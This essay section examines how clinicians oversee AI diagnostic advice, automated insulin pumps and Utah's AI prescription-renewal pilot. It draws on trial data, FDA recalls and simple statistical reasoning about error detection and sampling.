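### Explanations, delays and traffic lights

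Software designers can change what the doctor sees and when. The most popular idea is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that the doctor can spot faults in it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice, including its mistakes, in one of three formats.

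| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of GPT-4's first choice | Gain over radiologists without AI | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

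The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The ranked list did worst, although it resembles the way doctors are trained to think. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so the doctor stops looking for others.

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, which the paper attributes to doctors being better able to spot errors. The table gives little support for that explanation, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it had to set out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning received better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant effect in cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The researchers note that this last comparison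 excludes the cases in which the advice mattered most. Explanations may well help doctors, but the evidence that they help doctors catch errors is weak, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes increased trust in wrong advice.

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer until the doctor has committed to one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate*. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who gave their opinion first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, who scored 75%. The delay did not raise accuracy, but it may have protected some correct first opinions while making other doctors slower to accept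 good advice.

Doctors can still abandon a diagnosis they committed to before seeing AI advice. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 doctors in China diagnose five cases each, then showed them a model's ten most likely diagnoses, and then its reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved, but specialists did not. When the model's list omitted the correct diagnosis, doctors often did not improve, and some got worse.

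A warning about the specific case has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in using AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

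The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the traffic light was a second opinion. That may be why it worked, but the trial may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. Models might well share a mistake that arises naturally from a misleading case, as the doctors in the Spanish simulation did, and the light would then be green for wrong advice. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show how much the benchmark figure contributed.

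Hospitals could add a second human reader, which is standard in European breast screening. The largest relevant trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could reduce the amount of human reading. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading supported by AI, which cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and that no more cancers surfaced between screenings. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of harmless tumours.

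MASAI shows that good software can replace much of the second reader's work, but not whether a second reader would catch the errors that AI leads the first one to make. It also qualifies the findings of the mammogram experiment, because it used real software with its real error rate, and any over-reliance did not cancel the benefit.

Researchers have often planted errors in AI advice to measure how well doctors check it. They do not appear to have tested whether planting errors in routine work, and giving reviewers feedback afterwards, would keep them alert. The idea deserves a trial because feedback helped Mackworth's observers.

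### How review removes correct answers

A reviewer also has to leave correct answers alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial of 50 physicians by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, found that access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to diagnostic scores. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors with only conventional resources scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

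To see how a doctor can make a good model worse, suppose the model is right in a share *p* of cases. The doctor keeps a correct answer with probability *k*, and finds the right answer in a share *c* of the cases the model gets wrong. Together they are right in

*pk* + (1 − *p*)*c*

of all cases. This beats the model alone only if the errors the doctor corrects, (1 − *p*)*c*, outnumber the correct answers the doctor discards, *p*(1 − *k*).

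If the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor corrects a third of its errors, the corrections raise accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The doctor cancels that gain by discarding 3.7% of the model's correct answers. If the model is right 99% of the time and the doctor corrects the same share of errors, discarding one correct answer in 300 cancels the gain.

In Spitzer's study, radiologists rejected 6% to 9% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses even when these came with step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but rejecting a wrong diagnosis is easier than finding the right one. GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, so the radiologists must have lost more correct answers than they added.

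Later trials have found a smaller gap between AI alone and clinicians using AI, but they have not reversed it. In Everett's trial the AI alone scored 90%, not significantly more than clinicians working with it, and in the Spanish simulation the assistant alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. The article attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

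Aversion is compatible with the experiments on over-reliance, because the same doctor can accept plausible errors and reject correct advice that is unfamiliar. Telling doctors to be more sceptical would raise *c* and lower *k*, and telling them to trust the software would do the opposite. Doctors need help telling plausible errors from unfamiliar but correct advice, which the traffic light was meant to provide.

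"AI alone" is a slightly misleading phrase, because in most of these trials someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down. The Spanish assistant depended on the doctor to ask the right questions. Liu and colleagues cite reviews in which language models scored 84% to 93% on medical licensing exams but only 45% to 69% on tasks closer to practice. The gap may have shrunk, because those reviews and the trials above mostly cover models that newer ones have surpassed. Average scores also treat all mistakes alike, and a doctor who catches the few fatal ones could be worth having even if the average score falls.

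The case for leaving the doctor out is strongest for narrow tasks that researchers have tested directly. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. Among 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both rates met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

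### Lost skill

Checking AI advice requires the skill to do without it, and Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose skills they no longer used. A Polish study published in 2025 looked for this loss of skill in colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel. The study, which Zhou (2025) reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, that share fell from 28.4% before the doctors began using AI routinely to 22.4% afterwards.

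The study was observational and compared two periods, so other changes between them could have contributed to the drop. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. For differences between patients to explain the whole drop, adenomas would have to have been about a fifth less common in the second period, which would be a large change but a possible one. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then have all of them work without it.

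Beginners may respond differently. Liu and colleagues worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees who start with AI never learn to reason for themselves. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained in colonoscopy with AI later did better on their own than those trained conventionally. The software may have taught them what to look for. The study looked back at only six doctors, though, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

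Even if the Polish result is right, patients may still benefit overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI raises the rate by 9 points when doctors use it, and routine use lowers the rate by 6 points when they work without it, patients benefit on average as long as doctors use AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies.

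The loss of skill matters most when the AI misses a growth, because a doctor who is out of practice is also less likely to see it. To keep doctors in practice, hospitals could have them perform every tenth colonoscopy without AI, much as Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control for plant operators. The patients in those examinations would lose the extra detection that AI provides.

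## Automated insulin delivery

The doctors in those experiments could consider each recommendation before it affected a patient. In automated insulin delivery, a pump worn on the body adjusts a person's insulin every few minutes, day and night, which leaves no time for a clinician to approve the doses.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin. Too little insulin leaves their blood glucose high, which damages organs over the years and can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose, or hypoglycaemia, which can make a person confused or unconscious. Doctors generally want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and they judge a treatment largely by "time in range", the share of the day a patient spends between those limits.

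### One turn of the loop

A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes. A program on the pump or a phone predicts glucose about half an hour ahead, then raises, lowers or stops the insulin. The next reading reflects the result, so engineers call the system a closed loop. Control-IQ, made by the American company Tandem, adjusts insulin using both current and predicted glucose, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's notice *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* (2024).

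Companies keep many of their algorithms secret, but a simplified controller shows the logic. Let *G* be the glucose reading, *r* its change per minute, *T* the target, *S* the amount by which one unit of insulin eventually lowers glucose, and *I* the insulin from earlier doses that is still working. The extra insulin needed is

(*G* + 30*r* − *T*)/*S* − *I*.

In a made-up example, glucose is 180 and rising by 1 a minute, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and 1.2 units are still working. The program predicts that glucose will reach 210, which is 100 above the target and would take 2 units to correct. Subtracting the 1.2 units still working leaves 0.8. But a hard limit allows only 3 units of automatic insulin in any two hours, and the pump has already given 2.8, so it delivers 0.2 units and repeats the calculation five minutes later.

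The limit matters most when the reading is wrong. If the sensor showed a steady 250 while the true level was 110, the formula would call for another 1.6 units, enough to lower glucose by an extra 80. The 0.2 units that the limit allows would lower it by 10.

If glucose were 100 and falling by 1.5 a minute, the program would predict 55 and stop the insulin. It cannot remove insulin the pump has already delivered, so the user may also have to eat some sugar.

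A day has 288 five-minute cycles. A doctor who took ten seconds to approve each one would spend 48 minutes a day on a single patient, some of it overnight. Clinicians instead help choose the settings in advance and review the results at later appointments.

### What the user still has to do

*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes what each level of automation leaves to the user. Users of today's commercial systems, known as hybrid closed loops, still announce meals and exercise, allow for changes in how strongly insulin affects them, and deal with equipment failures. They announce meals in advance because insulin injected under the skin acts slowly. If the pump waits until the sensor shows glucose rising, most of the insulin takes effect late.

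These announcements produce some of the largest doses of the day. Suppose a person needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate and announces 90 grams for a meal that contains 60. The pump gives 9 units instead of 6, and the extra 3 would lower glucose by 150 mg/dL at the sensitivity used above. If the pump normally supplies 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, withholding it for two hours offsets only 1.6 of the extra units. The user's estimate can therefore do much more harm than a single automatic dose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) points out that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them.

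### What the trials found

*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) compared Control-IQ with a pump and sensor that left the adjustments to the user. The 168 participants were at least 14 years old. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it, according to the review *New closed-loop insulin systems* (2021). The rise with Control-IQ equals 2.4 more hours in range a day. The Control-IQ group also spent less time with low glucose, and everyone completed the trial.

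Later trials support this finding. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* (2025) pooled seven of them and found a gain of about 12 points. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined 46 trials with 4,113 participants and estimated gains of 20 to 25 points over ordinary pump therapy. The larger figure probably includes the benefit of using a glucose sensor, which Brown's control group already had. Industry supported most of the 46 trials, and the researchers found signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

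The evidence that automation reduces dangerously low glucose is weaker. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues rated the overall effect on time below 70 mg/dL as very uncertain, and the seven Control-IQ trials showed a daytime reduction of only about three minutes, which could be chance. People who inject insulin may have more to gain. In *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* (2025), participants whose long-term glucose was already fairly well controlled spent about 69 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL with automation (4.8 percentage points), though some of the people on injections had no continuous sensor to warn them of lows.

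Severe lows are too rare to measure in most trials. The same trial recorded 1.82 per 100 patient-years with automation, or about one for every 55 years of use. In children, the estimate in *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (2025) was compatible with anything from one-third fewer severe lows to more than four times as many.

That review also found eight cases of ketoacidosis among 519 young people, seven of them in the groups with automated delivery, and estimated that the rate was about twice as high with automation. Eight cases are few, but the finding is plausible because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin. If a pump stops, its user has almost no insulin left after a few hours, while people who inject usually have a long-acting dose in their body. Trials have shown convincingly that automation reduces high glucose, but not that it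 prevents emergencies.

### How the systems fail

A wrong sensor reading misleads both the controller and its user. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to throw away certain FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors that read too low. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* (2026) warns that users might respond to false low readings by eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, and an automated pump would also hold insulin back. The controller cannot correct a steady error like this because it keeps the sensor reading on target rather than the true glucose level. If a sensor reads 60 mg/dL too low, the true level will settle near 170 while the screen shows 110. The FDA advised using a finger-prick test, which measures glucose independently of the sensor, when readings don't match symptoms.

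Faults can also start outside the dosing software. In 2024, a phone app for Tandem's t:slim X2 pump kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. In 2025, FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* warned that faulty speaker wiring could stop some t:slim X2 pumps, and University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* gives the injury count. FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) describes torn tubing that could leak insulin inside Insulet's Omnipod 5, a pump worn directly on the skin. Most recently, some of Tandem's small Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and stopped delivering insulin, according to an FDA announcement carried by Newsroom America (2026).

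The FDA put all five problems in its most serious class of recall:

| Fault | Effect on insulin | Reports up to | Injuries | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App drains pump battery | Stops | April 2024 | 224 | 0 | FDA |
| Speaker wiring | Stops | August 2025 | 59 | 0 | University of Washington |
| Sensors read too low | Too little | January 2026 | 860 (serious) | 7 | FDA |
| Torn tubing | Too little | April 2026 | 476 (serious) | 0 | FDA |
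| False blockage alarms | Stops | October 2026 | 1,248 (serious) | 0 | Newsroom America |

Injury rates cannot be calculated from these counts because the notices do not say how many people used each product or for how long. The sensor figures also include people who inject insulin by hand, so they do not show that an automated pump contributed to any of the seven deaths. All seven happened outside the United States, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries* (2025).

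In all five cases people received too little insulin, but overdoses are also possible. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* reproduces a 2025 notice about Tandem software that could give an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low blood sugar. According to a recall text on the website Beudamed, gravity makes Medtronic's MiniMed pumps deliver too much insulin when the pump is higher than the point where the tube enters the body, and too little when it is lower.

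### Alarms and the fallback

Designers have given these systems a safe fallback for when the automation fails. In 2025 the FDA published a recall of Tandem software that could miscalculate the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data. Users could switch the automation off, and the pump would then follow a preset schedule of background insulin. The schedule does not adjust when glucose rises or falls, but it supplies roughly what the person needs between meals.

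If the pump stops, only the user can step in. Some Mobi pumps wrongly detect a failure in their vibration motor and stop delivering insulin, and the FDA's notice about the problem tells users to keep another way of taking insulin at hand. Failed speaker wiring in the t:slim X2 also stopped delivery. In both pumps, the part involved was meant to alert the user. Stopping protects against an overdose, but it is safe only until the insulin already in the body runs out, so someone has to notice the alarm.

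Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore or silence alarms after too many false or unimportant ones. It is often reasonable, because false alarms can outnumber real ones even when a device is rarely wrong. Suppose a pump checks for a blockage every five minutes and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. That is about two false alarms a week. If a real blockage occurs every two months, there will be about 17 false alarms for each real one, and a user who silences an alarm as false will be right nearly 95% of the time.

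The Mobi's false blockage alarms were more dangerous to ignore than most devices' false alarms, because the pump had already suspended insulin and would not restart until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. A half-asleep person who only silenced the alarm would get no insulin. Better detection would help more than telling users to be careful, since even a conscientious user can sleep through an alarm.

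The Omnipod leak had the opposite problem, because it sometimes set off no alarm. The FDA told users not to rely only on alarms. The pump's limit on automatic insulin did provide an indirect warning. If glucose stayed high even though the program had reached that limit, an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alert prompted the user to look for the cause. A hard limit can thus help reveal a fault as well as contain it, though here only after glucose had been high for some time.

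### Why delegation works comparatively well

The program decides only how much of one drug to give, and the sensor registers the effect within an hour or two. If a dose is slightly too large, the program gives less in the next cycles. By contrast, the owner of a trading agent may not know for years whether a loss came from bad judgement or bad luck, and an AI that issues prescriptions, as in Utah's pilots, may get no feedback for weeks. Designers can also set the limit on insulin close to what one person normally needs, whereas Citigroup's limit on a single order was thousands of times its average order.

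The supervisor is usually the patient, who has a strong reason to catch mistakes because a wrong dose makes them feel ill. Cigna's doctors did not suffer from a wrong denial. But motivation only partly explains why automated insulin delivery works. The pooled Control-IQ trials found that time in range rose by a similar amount during the day and at night, when most users were asleep. Very young children, whose parents have to supervise for them, also benefit. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) describes a trial of 102 children under six in which automation added about three hours a day in range. Routine dosing evidently works without anyone watching it. People are still needed to deal with broken equipment and with what the sensor cannot measure, such as a meal about to begin.

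### Doing without meal announcements

Several companies want to remove the need to announce meals. Lal and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that regulators had not cleared any commercial system for use without meal announcements. Some people already skip the announcements by using OpenAPS, free software that people with diabetes developed before companies sold automated systems. OpenAPS gives frequent small doses of insulin when glucose rises unexpectedly.

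The randomised trial CLOSE-IT tested this approach in adults who had first used the software with meal announcements for 12 weeks. Half then stopped announcing meals. After another 12 weeks, they spent 66% of their time in range, against 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, those who stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, or about half an hour a day, with a plausible range from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better. Many people might accept that difference to stop counting carbohydrates. But the results are preliminary, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets.

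Commercial systems are at an earlier stage. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, discusses the first human trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, which tested whether meal announcements could be optional. The trial put 24 adults through three three-week phases. Early results suggest that glucose can stay on target without announcements, but the trial was too small and too short to reveal rare failures.

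To cope with an unannounced meal, the program must respond quickly and strongly to a rise in glucose readings, which makes a falsely high reading more dangerous. A tight limit on automatic insulin would reduce that danger but leave too little insulin for a large meal. Software that adapts to its user could add another risk. Some open-source versions already adjust their estimate of a person's insulin sensitivity from recent doses and readings. If a pump were leaking, such a program might treat the resulting high glucose as insulin resistance and raise its doses, which would be too large once the user fitted a working pump.

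In the most advanced stage that Lal and colleagues describe, a person would "set-and-forget" the system every few days but still have to handle an occasional equipment failure. Bainbridge's objection to leaving people only the rare emergencies applies here. Counting carbohydrates is tedious, but it makes people look at their glucose several times a day, and they might then notice that the insulin isn't working.

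Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that a group led by the charity Breakthrough T1D has defined what a system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop. The definition covers systems built on AI but does not prescribe a technology.

Fully automatic delivery has gone further in trials on type 2 diabetes, in which most people still make some insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026), a review, describes a trial of the CamAPS HX system with 26 adults on dialysis. Their glucose was in range 53% of the time with the system and 38% with conventional treatment, and they had very few lows with either. The one severe low during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* (2026) describes a larger planned trial, in which 122 people will use the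 same system for six months and be compared with 122 others. That is 61 patient-years of automated delivery, enough to measure average glucose well but too little to show whether severe lows become rarer.

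## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah is testing whether AI can take over some drug prescribing. In January 2026, software made by the start-up Doctronic began handling requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Doctors have to approve every renewal at first, but the plan is for them to review fewer in stages until they check only a small sample. Other pilots have followed, including one in which an AI writes new prescriptions for acne.

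Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree with the relevant regulator not to enforce certain state rules against a company for a limited time. Federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

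### One renewal, step by step

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. A patient who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure, for example, creates a free account, proves their identity through an outside company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's. If it cannot do this, it turns the patient away.

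Next, the software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. This prevents the AI from renewing a dose that the patient's own doctor has changed.

The AI then asks much of what a doctor would ask, including what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests that are due. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Each renewal costs $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

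The AI may never start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician. The AI may renew only drugs on a fixed list, which originally had 192 entries. These ranged from vitamin E, for which a mistaken renewal would rarely matter, to blood thinners such as apixaban, for which it could contribute to serious bleeding.

### How the doctors are meant to step back

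The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

It is unclear whether these terms still apply. The posted text is headed "Draft", although state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. Dinsmore describes a first phase of 250 renewals in each drug class, followed directly by a 10% sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also puts the 10% sample in the second phase.

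According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as they stood in October 2026, each group of drugs now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. The office lists no change to the later phases. In April, it also told the state's medical board that the second phase requires a clinician to review renewals soon after the AI issues them. The agreement's original terms for those phases therefore appear to stand.

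The change to the first phase was an improvement. Under the original rule, 250 patients spread over 192 drugs came to about 1.3 per drug. The AI could have qualified to work independently by renewing common blood pressure pills, then started renewing blood thinners that doctors had hardly ever checked. The agreement's list sorts the drugs into nine classes. If the state uses those classes as its groups, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs have left the first phase, including 250 for the five drugs that prevent clots.

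The agreement also uses the rate at which doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark for progress, but it does not set a passing rate.

### The first results

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and doctors called 31% of those escalations overly cautious. For every 100 requests, that works out as follows:

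| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither doctor agreed | 2 |
| AI escalated, doctor agreed | 19 |
| AI escalated, doctor thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits when they agree with its software. Nothing suggests they were dishonest, and they questioned one recommendation in eleven. But they could easily decide borderline cases in the company's favor.

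The 97% figure deserves little weight. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Suppose two doctors each approved 91% of renewals at random, without reading them. At least one of the two would approve

1 − 0.09² = 99.2%

of them. A fairer test would give the second doctor a random sample of all the cases, without the first doctor's verdict. The second doctor might then object to some renewals that the first had approved.

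Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical board, that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That would be a sensible standard, but measuring it requires two doctors to judge the same cases independently, and reviewing only the disputed cases a second time is not enough.

The doctors and the AI could also agree and both be wrong, because the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention fainting and the AI did not ask, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. Doctors may also have deferred to the AI, as many clinicians did in the experiments with planted errors.

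The excessive caution is the least worrying result. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls it "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says the office is not rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would save doctors' time, but the extra approvals would be borderline cases, and the agreement rate for the old settings would no longer apply. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, warns of such "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after the initial scrutiny ends. Mello is a Stanford professor of health policy and law and a member of the state's advisory group on AI in healthcare.

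The office states that companies gain nothing by escalating less, but this is hard to believe when Doctronic charges $4. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, $4 pays for two minutes. Doctronic probably loses money on any renewal that a doctor examines properly, so it has a strong reason to want fewer escalations and an early end to the first phase.

### What a clean record can and can't rule out

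About three months after the launch, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had also rated the risk in cases where its doctors disagreed with the AI, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found vulnerabilities, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

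A clean record is reassuring only in proportion to its length. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of renewals, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the rate at which such a record would have a 5% chance of occurring, roughly 3/*n* for *n* renewals. For 250 renewals, that is about 1.2%, which would mean 120 serious errors a year in a service that handled 10,000 renewals annually. Another 1,000 renewals without a serious error would lower the limit to 0.24%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 in all.

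This assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they detect only a share *d*, the limit rises to about 3/(*nd*). The doctors who checked AI-drafted messages in Biro's experiment caught a third of the faulty ones. If the reviewers caught the same share, 250 renewals with no detected errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%.

In the third phase, the small sample becomes the main difficulty. Suppose that the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and that 0.5% of them, or five, are wrong. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals, and the chance that it includes at least one of the wrong ones is

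1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

Doctors who check a 10% sample, or 100 renewals, have a 39% chance of finding at least one error. They would have to check about 600 renewals to raise that chance to 95%. With a 5% sample, they would have a 22% chance of finding no errors for six months, while about 30 patients received a wrong renewal.

Sampling also means that doctors don't check at least 90% of renewals. Doctronic's doctors could use their time better by checking every renewal of a blood thinner and very few of vitamin E. The agreement does provide for another language model to review every conversation. That could catch far more errors than the doctors' sample, as long as the two models don't have the same weaknesses.

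### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients who are not reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

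The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They complained in a footnote that writing such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the state's open-meetings law.

If the doctors were reading what they approved, the reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it is weaker against the board's argument that every refill needs a clinician, because most refills in the third phase would not have one. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the state now presents proposals to the group before approving a pilot.

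The American College of Physicians also argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition, and that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use. The statistics above support this. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the suspension and warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The Next Web (2026) accepted that the pilot might prove safe and valuable, but doubted that a state commerce office and a company founded in 2023 should produce the evidence.

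### Missing health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic's AI could renew a drug without seeing the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not whether their kidneys are failing or whether a hospital has told them to stop taking a drug.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered three responses in May. The state could require access to the record or a free video appointment with a clinician, recommend these and ask patients who decline why, or change nothing. The office chose the second option, reasoning that a requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

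The memorandum also compares the AI with how people get refills now. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve requests from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in Utah can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. This is a fair reply to the board, which describes a careful reassessment at every refill that does not always happen in practice. But an emergency refill covers a short gap, while Doctronic's customers may use it as their regular source of refills. The memorandum concedes that a full record is most informative for long-term illness.

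Two of the memorandum's other arguments are weaker. One is that a doctor reviews every renewal, which will stop being true if the pilot succeeds. The other is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, and the memorandum describes kidney tests for people on metformin and thyroid tests as useful information in a medical record. It also proposes requiring recent laboratory results before the AI renews certain blood thinners or the diuretic chlorthalidone.

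The memorandum also proposed asking patients about bleeding before each blood thinner renewal, regular doctor visits for people on long-term prednisone, and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. The state's slides for the board mention better access to records and clearer procedures for certain drugs, but its October list of contract changes includes neither.

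### What easier access is worth

The case for the pilot is that many people go without medicine they need. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, cannot get an appointment for three weeks and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke.

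Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, in which he includes the cost of the drug. A national total cannot show how many deaths an app would prevent.

Whether AI prescribing does more good than harm depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 users would have got the same renewal from their own doctor within a few days, and 50 would have gone without for weeks. The health benefit goes mainly to the 50, but all 1,000 face the risk of an AI's error instead of a doctor's. The benefit clearly outweighs the risk if the AI makes no more mistakes than a hurried doctor working through a queue. If it makes many more, the result depends on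 how badly the 50 needed their drugs.

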